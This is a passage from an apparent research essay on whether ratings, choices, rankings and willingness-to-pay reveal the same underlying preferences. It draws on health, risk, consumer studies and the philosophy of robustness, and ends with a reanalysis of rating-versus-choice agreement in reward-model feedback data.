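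Pairs in which one health state is better than the other are still useful for checking whether people can do a task. Krabbe and colleagues, for example, counted a student's answer as inconsistent if it did not give the better state a higher value.

| | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two closest dominated pairs | 12.5% | 17.8% | 21.6% | 50.5% |
| All 43 dominated pairs | 3.4% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 10.6% |

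The 50.5% for WTP looks no better than chance, but some of the failures may be ties. A student who offered the same round sum to escape both states would fail to value the better one more without reversing the order. Either way, half the students' offers did not distinguish some pain alone, or some anxiety alone, from the two together. The averages were still in the right order, at 81 for the combination, 86 for pain alone and 87 for anxiety alone. The rating scale may have done best partly because students could see where they had already placed the other states, while in the WTP task they valued one state at a time.

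Dominance caused the paired comparisons to fail. To save time, Krabbe and colleagues asked only about the 35 pairs without a dominant state. They planned to turn the choices into a scale with a standard method that places two states further apart the larger the share of people who prefer the same one, so a 95% majority implies a greater distance than a 60% majority. If everyone makes the same choice, as they should for a dominated pair, the method can't measure the distance. Leaving these pairs out meant that more than half the distances were missing, and small changes in the remaining data then changed the whole scale. Filling the gaps with expected answers didn't help, so the researchers reported no results for paired comparisons. The study therefore does not compare choices with ratings or prices, the comparison that matters most for reward models trained on choices.

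The full MTMM analysis failed for a related reason. Krabbe and colleagues had treated the 13 health states as 13 traits. Within a method, values for states of similar severity were moderately correlated across students, but the correlation weakened as the states became less alike, a pattern called a simplex. Values for having some trouble walking were unrelated to values for a state with severe problems in three areas and some pain. The analysis requires traits that are distinct but all related to some degree, and these were either near-duplicates or unrelated. Grouping the states into mild, moderate and severe didn't produce meaningful results either. Krabbe and colleagues concluded that the full analysis is unsuited to options ordered in this way.

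An earlier study they discuss, from 1991, avoided this problem by using aspects of health as traits. No aspect dominates another, so the matrix could be interpreted. Participants judged how much different levels of problems with things like physical suffering or social relationships would affect their overall quality of life. When they reported on their own health, their answers met the standards for construct validity. When they gave preferences about the same aspects by similar methods, their answers contained much method variance and little valid trait variance. Since the people and topics were the same, it's hard to blame inattentive participants or badly chosen aspects. The results suggest that people can report how much pain they have more consistently than they can say how much avoiding it matters to them.

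Researchers testing preferences between chatbot answers can check attention by including a few pairs in which one answer is obviously better, but they should leave these pairs out when they calculate convergence.

### Ranking programs and paying for them

Governments also need to know what people value when several health programs compete for one budget. They can ask people to rank the programs or to say how much they would pay for each. Olsen, Donaldson and Shackley (2005), in *Implicit versus explicit ranking*, compared these methods in interviews with 1,240 people in six European countries. People first ranked three programs by importance, then stated the most their household would contribute each year to each one. Interviewers pointed out any inconsistencies and let people correct them.

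Both sets of answers were sorted by how many distinctions people made. A strong ranking puts all three programs in order, a weak one separates one program from the other two, and the remaining answers treat all three alike. Averaged over the six countries, 73% of people gave a strong ranking when asked to rank, but 23% named three different sums of money. The two answers fell into the same category for 34% of people, ranging from 13% in Denmark to 49% in Scotland.

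This unusual measure of agreement compares how many distinctions people made, not which programs they favored. Someone who ranks A above B above C and offers $50 for A and $20 each for B and C counts as inconsistent, though the two answers don't conflict. Someone who ranks A first and C last but offers the most for C counts as consistent. The low figures therefore mean people often offered equal sums for programs they had ranked differently. They don't measure how often the offers reversed the ranking.

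Equal offers were common, with 292 people offering the same positive amount for all three programs and 267 offering nothing for any of them. Nearly three quarters of these people had just ranked all three. Olsen and colleagues think that those who offered equal positive amounts were expressing a positive attitude toward all the programs rather than a preference among them. But they may instead have had a fixed amount in mind for good causes and offered it each time. In that case, they may well have a preference that their offers don't show, and the equal offers should be treated as missing data rather than as evidence against the ranking.

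The two questions may also have measured different things. People ranked how important the programs were, presumably for everyone, but the payment came from their own household. A healthy young person could reasonably think a program for the elderly is the most important and still not want to pay more for it. In Norway, interviewers asked some of the people with inconsistent answers which method the health service should use to set priorities. Of these, 75% chose their ranking and 19% chose their payments.

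In Ireland, the researchers tried to fix the problem by asking people how much more they would pay for a higher-ranked program than for the one below it. The standard question often fails to reveal this difference, but asking for it directly didn't make people more consistent. Irish answers were already more consistent than most, so there was less room for improvement.

### Agreement about the favorite

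Researchers who study environmental and consumer goods often use each method with a different group of people. They fit a statistical model to each group's answers and test whether the models match. This test can show whether the methods lead to the same conclusions about a population, but not whether any one person answers consistently.

Boyle, Holmes and colleagues (2001) compared ratings, rankings and choices of a single option in *A Comparison of Conjoint Analysis Response Formats*. Ratings imply a ranking, and a ranking implies a choice, so they converted the more detailed answers into the simpler formats. If the methods are equivalent, a model based on converted ratings should match one based on real rankings or choices, but they could not establish that it did. They also found that people often gave several options the same rating, and that letting people choose none of the options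 changed some estimated preferences.

Some research has found that methods agree better about people's favorite options than about how they rank the rest. Siikamäki and Layton (2006), in *Discrete Choice Survey Experiments*, compared a choice method with a rating and ranking method for the same changes in environmental quality. The results were consistent when they used only each person's preferred option. When they added the lower ranks, they could no longer treat the data from the two methods as coming from the same preferences. Allowing preferences to vary between people did not remove the conflict.

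The way researchers analyze rankings may contribute to this. Yangui, Akaichi and colleagues (2014), in *Are ranking preferences information methods comparable with the choice experiment information*, describe the usual model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The probability that someone ranks five options in the order A, B, C, D, E is:

P(A from all five) × P(B from B, C, D, E) × P(C from C, D, E) × P(D from D, E)

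The model assumes that people choose their fourth option as carefully as their first, and by the same standards. If someone thinks hard about the best option and then fills in the rest quickly, the later ranks will mostly add noise. They could also add bias if people rank the worst options by looking for faults instead of merits. Yangui and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rankings and choices matched for the favorite. In one of these, the differences grew when people had more options to rank.

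In their own experiment, they divided 220 people in Barcelona between four tasks about olive oil. One group made hypothetical choices. The other three groups knew they might have to buy a bottle: one chose between oils, one ranked them, and one repeatedly picked the best and worst. In every task, people valued extra virgin oil most and refined oil least. But the estimated premium for extra virgin over virgin oil ranged from 0.76 to 1.48 euros per bottle, depending on the task and on how many of the ranks were analysed. A shop could therefore use any of the methods to find out which oil customers like best, but couldn't rely on them to set the price.

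### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two groups with the same preferences can produce different models if one group's preferences are elicited with a noisier method. Suppose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and option A is worth 2 units more than option B to everyone. If the noise term β is 1, people choose A 88% of the time, and if β is 2, they choose it 73% of the time. A model that assumes the same noise for both methods will estimate a smaller difference in value for the group that used the noisier one.

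*Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods* (2002) applies this idea to seven ways of valuing the same good, each used with a separate group. One group made a real purchase, and the other six answered hypothetical questions. When the researchers analyzed each method separately, the estimates of willingness to pay differed about as much as in earlier studies. They then fitted one model to all the data, allowing each method its own level of noise, and found that the noise differed substantially. The data from at least four of the seven methods, and possibly five, were consistent with the same underlying preferences.

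This is one of the more favorable results for the idea that different methods measure the same thing. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding agreement, because small samples or very noisy answers can hide a real difference. The result also suggests that researchers who compare methods without accounting for differences in noise will sometimes report conflicts that don't exist.

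Two methods can also produce different estimates of how much people will pay but similar rankings of who will pay more. Van der Pol, Sheill and colleagues (2008), in *Convergent validity between a discrete choice experiment and a direct, open-ended method*, interviewed 292 women in Calgary. The women chose between options that differed in several attributes, including cost, and the researchers inferred WTP from how much cost affected the choices. They also asked the women directly how much they would pay. The direct answers were much lower on average, but women who gave higher direct answers were also willing to pay more according to their choices. The two methods also gave similar preferred levels for two of the three attributes tested. Such agreement would be enough to identify which women value something most, but not to decide whether it is worth its cost.

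### Attitudes to risk

The largest comparisons of methods are about risk preference, or how willing people are to accept uncertain or dangerous outcomes. Psychologists usually ask people whether they like taking risks, while economists prefer to watch them gamble with real money. A third approach is to ask people how often they do risky things such as smoking or gambling. Researchers often treat these measures as interchangeable.

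Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin. In one task, people pumped up a simulated balloon. Each pump earned them money, but if the balloon burst, they lost what they had earned from it. The table shows the average correlations between measures, with the effects of age, sex and location removed.

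| | Questionnaires | Tasks | Reports of risky behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .20 | .06 | .13 |
| Tasks | .06 | .08 | .03 |
| Reports of risky behavior | .13 | .03 | .18 |

The tasks barely agreed even with each other. Frey and colleagues also ranked participants from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If measures agree, some people will consistently rank high and others low, so the averages will spread out. For the tasks, the spread was almost the same as for random ranks. It was clearly wider for the questionnaires, though still far narrower than perfect agreement would produce.

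Researchers also compared each of these 1,507 people's choices across six gambling tasks. They classified a person as risk-seeking in a task if that person took more risk than someone trying to maximize average winnings would, and otherwise as risk-averse. Nobody was risk-seeking in the balloon task, but 79% were in a card game. Only 13% of people got the same classification in all six tasks. When the results were shuffled between people, 9% still did, so most of this agreement was due to how common each classification was. Correcting for measurement error and for differences in people's numerical skills hardly changed the results.

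Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, somewhat like the general factor in intelligence. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the factor accounted for 61% of the variance the statistical model explained, and that its reliability over six months was .85 in 109 people. So people differ in a stable way in something that many of the measures share. But the factor comes mainly from questionnaires and extends to reports of risky behavior, and people describe themselves in both. Part of it could therefore be a stable way of describing oneself, the kind of method variance Campbell and Fiske warned about. Risky behaviors such as smoking are fairly specific facts, so their link to the factor is better evidence of a real preference than agreement between two sets of opinions would be.

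### The newest evidence on risk

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running surveys. To test whether the measures agreed, they calculated more than 65,000 correlations between them, which averaged .17 overall. Questionnaire measures correlated .41 with each other, reports of risky behavior .21, and tasks .20. Correlations between measures of different kinds were about .1 or lower.

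Retesting gave average reliabilities of .61 for questionnaires, .60 for reports of risky behavior and .25 for tasks. Unlike the figures from the health study, these can be used, at least roughly, to correct correlations for attenuation. If questionnaires and tasks measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate at about √(.61 × .25), or .39. Their observed correlation is at most .1, which corrects to about .26, so noise can't explain most of the disagreement between them. Among the tasks, an observed correlation of .20 corrects to .80, so noise would explain most of their disagreement.

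That last figure is fragile because the averages come from different sets of measures, and because a small change in a reliability as low as .25 changes the result a lot. Bagaïni and colleagues took a different approach and found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. If noise were the main problem, more reliable measures should have agreed noticeably better. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, explained 11.2% of the variation, and whether they were of the same kind explained 7.5%.

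The low ceiling of .39 also shows why a fixed standard for convergence can mislead. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of measures of uncertainty preference, cites a convention that two measures of the same thing should correlate at least .5. A typical questionnaire and a typical gambling task could not reach .5 even if they measured identical preferences. Such a threshold makes more sense after correcting for noise or improving the tasks.

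Questionnaires and tasks may give different results for several reasons. When people say whether they like taking risks, they can draw on memories of many situations, while a task records a few decisions in a single artificial one. Results on tasks also depend on how well people understand probabilities, and most tasks are about money, whereas questionnaires cover areas such as health, work and recreation. Bagaïni and colleagues found similar results when they treated all the tasks as one financial domain, so how the tasks were classified doesn't seem to explain the gap. Still, a person could sensibly be cautious with small bets and willing to take risks when climbing. Low agreement between the methods is therefore evidence against a single general preference for risk, but people may still have consistent preferences about particular risks.

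### Where preferences pass

The table lists the main comparisons. "Group" means that researchers compared averages or models of whole groups, rather than measuring correlations across people or agreement within a person.

| Domain | Methods | Level of analysis | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health states | Rating, standard gamble, time trade-off, WTP | Group | Correlations close to 1 |
| Health states | Standard gamble and time trade-off | Across people | .69 |
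| Health states | The other five pairs of these methods | Across people | .15 to .25 |
| Aspects of health | Three rating-type methods | Across people | Little valid trait variance |
| Health programs | Ranking and WTP | Within a person | Same number of distinctions for 34% |
| Environmental quality | Choice and ranking | Group | Consistent for the favorite, not for lower ranks |
| Olive oil | Choice, ranking, best and worst | Group | Same order of oil types, different premiums |
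| One good sold or offered hypothetically | Seven methods | Group | Same preferences plausible for four or five |
| Survey in Calgary | Choice and direct WTP | Across people | Same people pay more, but amounts differ |
| Risk | Questionnaires with each other | Across people | .41 |
| Risk | Tasks with each other | Across people | .20 |
| Risk | Questionnaires with tasks | Across people | About .1 or lower |
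| Risk | Six gambling tasks | Within a person | Same classification for 13%, against 9% by chance |

The evidence that a preference exists is most convincing when different methods agree on how a group ranks clearly different options, or on which option people like best. Methods agree much less often on amounts of money. Across people, the strongest results come from similar methods, such as the standard gamble and time trade-off, or two questionnaires, but shared method variance is also hardest to rule out in these cases.

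There is little evidence about individuals, and what exists is discouraging. Only two of the comparisons in the table test whether each person is consistent across methods, and neither counts how often two methods put the same pair of options in the same order. The study of health programs counted distinctions, and the study of gambling tasks classified people rather than options. Discrimination has been studied even less. The preferences failed the most direct test of it, which was in the 1991 study of health.

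## Whether agreement shows that a preference exists

Agreement between elicitation methods is good evidence that a preference exists when the only other explanation is luck. If a person chooses answer A over answer B, rates it higher, ranks it higher and offers more money for it, the four results are unlikely to match by chance. Scientists have used the same reasoning to argue that molecules exist. Agreement is much weaker evidence when something other than a preference could have produced it.

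### The argument from coincidence

In the early 1900s, some scientists still doubted that molecules were real. The physicist Jean Perrin answered them by estimating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. *Jean Perrin and the philosophers’ stories* describes the best-known part of his argument, which used 13 different procedures. These included measurements based on how tiny grains spread out in a liquid, the blue of the sky, and the helium that radium gives off. The estimates ranged from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Any of the procedures could have been faulty, but if molecules didn't exist, there would be no reason for all 13 to produce nearly the same number. A common cause, the actual number of molecules, explains the agreement better than luck does.

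Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Small dense bodies in blood platelets show up in the same places under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two microscopes rely on what Hacking called "essentially unrelated chunks of physics," so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false picture.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust when several independent methods reach it. He argues that people use robustness to judge what is real even in ordinary perception. For example, we believe a table is real because its edges are in the same place whether we look or touch. He also treats Campbell and Fiske's criterion of convergence as a form of robustness, and their criterion of discrimination as a safeguard against measures that agree only because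 they are insensitive to what they should measure.

For preferences, the proposed common cause is the person's preference for A. The argument is weaker here than in Perrin's case, because his procedures could have given almost any number, while a comparison of two answers can only come out two ways. Researchers can strengthen it by using more answers. Five answers can be ordered in 120 ways, so two methods would produce the same order by luck only once in 120 times. However, noise makes a perfect match fairly rare even when the preference is real.

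### The argument in numbers

Suppose that someone who prefers A reports this correctly with probability 0.9 under each of the four methods, and that someone with no preference answers by coin toss. If the errors are independent, the first person will favor A all four times with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the second with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. Agreement on A is therefore about 10 times as likely if the person prefers A as if they have no preference, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

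Each answer contributes a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and multiplying four of these gives 10.5. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) sets out the conditions that justify the multiplication. The answers must be independent of each other both among people who prefer A and among people who don't. For example, once we know that a person has no preference, learning that they chose A must not help us predict how they will rate it.

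The probability that the person prefers A depends on both the ratio and how common preferences are. If people have a preference in half of such comparisons, and favor A as often as B, four answers for A raise the probability that this person has a preference from 50% to 84%.

Now suppose that people without a preference go by a single cue in every task, such as which answer has bullet points. The cue then determines all four answers, so all four favor A with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.66/0.5, or 1.3, compared with 1.8 for a single answer. The three extra answers weaken the case for a preference because a shared cue always produces perfect agreement, while a real preference with some noise produces it only 66% of the time. With the same starting assumptions as before, four answers for A would lower the probability that the person has any preference from 50% to about 40%.

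Stegenga and Menon describe other cases where pieces of evidence support a conclusion separately but not together. In one, a murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Each trait is more common among suspects from La Jolla than among the other suspects (60% versus 40%), but having both is half as common among the La Jolla suspects (20% versus 40%). A detective who just counted clues would suspect someone from La Jolla, although the two clues together favor the other suspects.

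Researchers rarely know whether a shared cue is influencing the answers. The table gives the likelihood ratio for different probabilities that such a cue would determine every answer if there were no preference. The eight answers come from asking twice with each method, as in the strict rule for a convergent case.

| Chance of a shared cue | Four answers, all for A | Eight answers, all for A |
|---|---|---|
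| 0% | 10.5 | 110 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 49 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

If there is a 10% chance of a shared cue, doubling the number of answers from four to eight only raises the ratio from 6.2 to 8.0. With four answers, reducing the chance of a cue from 50% to 10% raises the ratio from 2.3 to 6.2. Once people have answered by every method, researchers will therefore usually learn more by looking for shared causes than by asking the same questions again.

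### Sources of false agreement

Agreement of this kind has misled biologists. Stegenga and Menon recount that in the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under both electron and light microscopes, and after preserving the bacteria in several ways. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created the mesosomes. The microscopes worked in different ways, but the evidence still depended on a shared step in the preparation.

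Methods of eliciting preferences may agree because people remember their earlier answers or want to look consistent. Holding separate sessions reduces this problem, but people may remember a striking answer for weeks. To test whether people are relying on memory, researchers can change a few of the options between sessions. For example, they can insert a factual error into the option a person chose, then ask the person to rate it. People who rely on memory will tend to still favor it, while people who judge the text afresh often won't. Researchers can also randomly vary the time between sessions. If ratings match choices for 85% of pairs on the same day but only 70% two weeks later, memory may explain the difference, although some people may have changed their minds. The lower figure is the safer estimate of agreement.

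An early number can also influence later answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet almost everyone offered more for the better of two wines, so the prices made sense relative to each other even though an arbitrary number had influenced their level. An anchor that raises every price equally doesn't change the order of A and B, but an anchor attached only to A might. Someone who first sees A next to a suggested price of $10 may offer more for it, come to see it as more valuable, and then choose it. To check for this, researchers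 can randomize which option comes first and what number appears beside it. If later answers follow the random number under every method, the anchor produced the agreement.

A surface cue such as length can have the same effect without any carryover between tasks. Researchers can test for this by adding sentences to B that contain no new information. If the person switches to B under every method, length was affecting all the results. But the person may actually want a longer answer, for instance because a longer email seems more polite. To check, researchers can tell the person that the added sentences contain nothing new and ask again. If they still favor the longer version, they probably do prefer longer answers. If they go back to A, they were only using length as a sign of something else, such as thoroughness.

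Finally, methods will agree on pairs where one answer is obviously better, as with the health states that dominated others. To see how much of the agreement comes from such pairs, researchers can compare each person's ratings with that person's own choices and with those of a randomly selected stranger. If the ratings match the person's own choices for 85% of pairs and the stranger's for 83%, nearly all the agreement comes from differences in quality that everybody sees. Researchers should repeat the comparison on pairs where people disagree, because only those can show whether a person's answers reflect individual taste.

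Failing one of these checks doesn't mean that the person has no preference. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacteria into another. Stegenga and Menon point out that all six depended on the same method of purifying the substance, and critics objected that the purified samples could have contained up to 5% undetected protein. The evidence was less independent than it looked, but the substance was DNA. Similarly, someone who goes by length in every task might prefer the same answer after reading both carefully, though the researchers don't have good evidence of that yet.

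### Whether correlations can establish validity

Even if researchers rule out every shared cue they can think of, agreement may be the wrong kind of evidence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations cannot show that a test meets this standard. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because foot size and reading ability both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability. Likewise, four methods of asking about preferences could correlate perfectly without a preference causing any of the answers.

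The best reply is to treat agreement as evidence for a causal claim and to add experiments that test the claim more directly. If someone seems to prefer accurate answers, researchers can correct an error in answer B and see whether the person's choices, ratings, rankings and prices all move toward B. They should move less after an edit that changes as many words but no facts. If both happen, accuracy is affecting the person's responses, which correlations alone could not show.

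This does not fully answer the objection. The edit might affect four separate response processes, one for each method, with no single preference behind them. That is less likely if the same edits affect all four and the same irrelevant edits affect none, but it is still possible. Even if the four processes are separate, one could still say that the person prefers accurate answers, if having a preference just means being disposed to favor them however one is asked.

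The statistical models that researchers fit to such data contain latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, like the trait scores in models of the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that these models can only be interpreted consistently if the latent variable is real. They also argue that a model of differences between people does not describe causes within an individual. A latent taste for accuracy might explain why Ana puts more weight on accuracy than Ben does without showing what made Ana choose A over B. To find that out, researchers would have to edit the answers Ana sees and record how her choices change.

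### Counting methods and weighing disagreements

Philosophers of science also disagree about how well the argument from coincidence works outside a few famous cases. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, accepts that Perrin's argument was convincing but thinks scientists are rarely in such a good position. One difficulty is knowing whether two techniques are independent. Scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so the two can hardly count as separate evidence. Survey researchers would make the same mistake if they reworded a rating question until the ratings matched people's choices, then presented the match as a finding.

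Wimsatt gives an example where nobody noticed the problem for years. Biologists had built 12 mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favor traits because they benefit a group. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. When a biologist named Wade tested this on flour beetles, he found that group selection was a strong force. He then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which biased the models against group selection. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, even those by biologists sympathetic to the idea.

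Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can safely share an assumption if it is well established. All four elicitation methods assume that people can read the answers, for example, but this doesn't make their agreement suspicious. Agreement is suspicious when the methods share a doubtful assumption. Researchers also don't need to count independent methods. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that probabilistic independence fails to capture the kind of diversity that matters, and favors an approach based on eliminating alternatives, in which a new method is valuable if it can rule out an explanation that earlier results left open. That is why asking for a price adds more to a choice than asking for a ranking does. Likewise, the checks for memory, anchors and length each target a specific rival explanation.

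Robert Hudson goes further than Stegenga in his book *Seeing Things* (2014). He argues that scientists mostly rely on the most reliable method and can safely ignore the others. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stegenga objects that ignoring the other methods throws away evidence. If one small randomized trial found that a drug reduced deaths, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind found that it increased them, doctors shouldn't ignore the ten studies. Hudson's advice also requires knowing which method is most reliable. Nobody has shown that choice, or any other method, is the most reliable one for preferences.

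But Hudson also recommends what he calls targeted testing, where scientists choose a new test to settle a particular doubt. This works well for preferences. Tversky and colleagues did something similar when they used choices between bets and cash to find out which price was inconsistent with those choices.

Stegenga considers disagreement the hardest problem. Some evidence suggests that influenza spreads mainly through close contact, and other evidence that it also spreads through the air over longer distances. Clinical experience, animal experiments and mathematical models give results in such different forms that there is no agreed way to weigh them. He concludes that in such cases robustness is "worse than useless," because having several kinds of evidence created the difficulty. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey, 2015) responds to this criticism with examples from clinical research.

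The problem is less serious for preferences, because all four methods can at least put the same two answers in order. Researchers also don't have to weigh conflicting results if they only make claims about pairs where the methods agree. Wimsatt points out that we can also learn about instruments when they measure the same thing and disagree. For example, psychologists learned about scale compatibility by asking why prices and choices conflicted.

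Reporting only the pairs where the methods agree can make the evidence for a preference look much stronger than it is. Someone who picks at random between two options in 1,000 pairs, under each of four methods, will give the same answer all four times on about 125 pairs. Researchers need to report how many pairs they tested and on how many they would expect the methods to agree by chance.

The restriction also discards real preferences that vary with the situation. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many images of Mars to remove random noise and also removed its moon Deimos, which was in a different place each time. Similarly, a person's preference for brief answers on a phone and thorough ones at a desk might look like noise if researchers ignored the setting. They should therefore hold the situation constant or specify it as part of the preference.

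### When people build the same answer every time

Even if the answers pass every check and the methods still agree, a constructivist, who thinks people form many preferences while answering, can deny that the person had a preference beforehand. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade compare measuring such preferences to architecture, which helps to build something new and can be done well or badly, rather than to archaeology, which uncovers something that was already there.

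A person can also construct a preference the same way every time. Suppose someone always looks for factual errors first and, if there are none, favors the shorter answer. When they first see A and B, they have no stored opinion about either, but they will favor the same one whether they choose, rate, rank or name a price. Slovic's experiments include many cases where the form of the question changes how people construct their preferences, but it doesn't have to change them every time.

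The constructivist is right that agreement between methods cannot distinguish a stored preference from one that a person reliably builds on request. Few people have memorized 17 × 24, but many would get 408 by mental arithmetic, on paper or with a calculator. Getting the same answer each way is good evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the method, but no evidence that they knew it in advance.

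In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff discusses when people are likely to have articulated values, which they have already worked out in enough detail to apply to a specific question. At the other extreme, people have only basic values, such as caring about honesty or health, and must work out what these imply. People are more likely to have articulated values when a topic is familiar and affects them personally, when they have experienced those effects, and when the question comes in a form they recognize. They are less likely to have them when the options involve conflicting roles or many different consequences.

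These conditions help researchers estimate how common preferences are before they look at any answers. Someone who writes work emails every day probably has views about tone and length, but may have no view on which of two explanations of a tax treaty is better. If people have a preference in 80% of email comparisons, four independent answers for A raise the probability of a preference to 95%. If they have one in only 20% of tax treaty comparisons, the same four answers raise it to 57%. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, and the final probabilities differ because the starting probabilities differ.

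### Whether a stable disposition is enough for a miss

Suppose a person had never thought about A or B before being asked, but reliably favors A whenever anyone asks. Whether a reward model that ranks B higher has missed a preference depends on what counts as having one.

One view is that a stable disposition is enough for a preference to exist. Manheim and Garrabrant's goal G only has to assign a value to each state, whether those values are stored or worked out when needed. Most users have never seen the output a chatbot is about to produce, so if a preference had to be stored in advance, a reward model could hardly ever miss one, however much people disliked the output. A stable disposition also supports predictions about what the person would say if asked in another way, and claims that a reward model missed a preference are supposed to provide such predictions.

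The opposite view is that a disposition to answer in a certain way is not yet a preference. Someone may favor confident answers under every method without realizing it. If they find out and decide they would rather have accurate answers, a reward model that ranked the confident answer lower did not fail them. In all four methods, people also evaluate answers, but the methods don't record which answer people go back to or which one helped them. A disposition could therefore be stable across all four without showing up in anything the person does afterwards.

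It seems best to count a stable disposition as a preference if it existed before the study and the person keeps it after learning what drives it. The first condition matters because an experiment can create a disposition. The students in the social security experiment gave prices that made sense relative to one another, but a few minutes earlier the experimenters had influenced how high those prices would be. Researchers can test for this by randomly varying the earlier questions and checking whether the person's ranking stays the same.

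The second condition excludes dispositions that people would reject as mistakes. Researchers can tell a person that length predicted their answers, show them a few examples and ask whether they want to change anything. The researchers shouldn't argue, because people may give in just to look consistent, as some of the people Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed may have done. If the person changes their mind, the original agreement supports only the narrower claim that the reward model failed to predict how this person would answer.

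### The strongest and weakest cases

Agreement is the strongest evidence of a preference when someone has judged familiar kinds of answers by different methods on different days and favored the same one each time. Corrections to the text should change the person's judgments under every method, while padding, anchors and reminders of earlier judgments should not. With eight answers and a 1% chance of a shared cue, the likelihood ratio is about 49. If people have a preference in half of such comparisons, the probability that this person has one rises to about 96%. If the person also keeps the same order after learning what influenced it, a reward model that ranks the answers the other way has missed a preference. This evidence doesn't show how strong the preference is, or that the person had thought about it before.

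Agreement is the weakest evidence of a preference when it comes from four quick answers in a single session, about an unfamiliar topic, where the chosen answer is also the longer one. If a shared cue is as likely as not, the likelihood ratio is only 2.3. Even if people have a preference in half of such comparisons, agreement raises the probability of a preference only from 50% to 54%, and the starting probability would probably be lower for an unfamiliar topic. Researchers could reasonably conclude that something about the answers or the session pushed this person toward A each time, but they would have little reason to say that the person wanted A, or that a reward model was wrong to rank B higher.

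## How far feedback formats agree in reward learning

Developers can train a reward model on choices or on ratings. If people have preferences between chatbot answers, both formats should rank any two answers the same way. Few studies have checked this with the same people in both formats, and the best-known comparison used different people for each.

### Ratings and choices from different people

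Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected feedback on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Some people saw one response at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. Others saw both and picked the better one or called them equal. The paper calls this second format ranking, but with only two responses it amounts to a choice.

Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers into one label. They then compared the order implied by the ratings with the order from the choices. Each table cell shows a share of all pairs.

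| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The paper's main result is that the two formats disagree on about 60% of pairs. That figure is correct, since the three cells where they match add up to 40.6%, but most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

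Many of these ties probably come from the rating scale. People gave a large share of responses the top score of 7, so two good responses could get the same score even if one was better. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people, they rounded average ratings to whole numbers. If they did the same here, average ratings of 4.7 and 5.3 counted as a tie.

Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the same winner in 27.3% of all pairs, so they agreed in about 66% of the cases where both produced one. Random choices would agree half the time. With only about 207 such cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 59% to 72%.

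Another way to handle ties is to give half credit when only one format produces one. Agreement is then 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%. Bansal and colleagues used the same scoring for agreement between people within the choice format and got 62.7%. By this measure, changing the format adds almost no disagreement beyond what is usual between people.

The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first measures agreement between two pooled labels and the second measures agreement between a pooled label and a single annotator's answer. Pooling removes some noise, so two pooled labels from the same format would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time, and the comparison may hide some effect of format. Half credit is also generous. The score would be about 56% even if the ratings and choices were unrelated but ties were as common as in the table, so both kinds of agreement are weak.

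The study also cannot show that any one person's preference was unstable, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices. If Ana rates response 1 higher and Ben chooses response 2, each may have a stable preference that every method would reveal.

One judge, the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, used both formats. It rated and compared responses in about 42,000 pairs, and the two results matched for 42% of them. Where neither result was a tie, they agreed about 62% of the time. This conflict is within a single judge, but it tells us little about whether people contradict themselves.

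### Why the two formats differ

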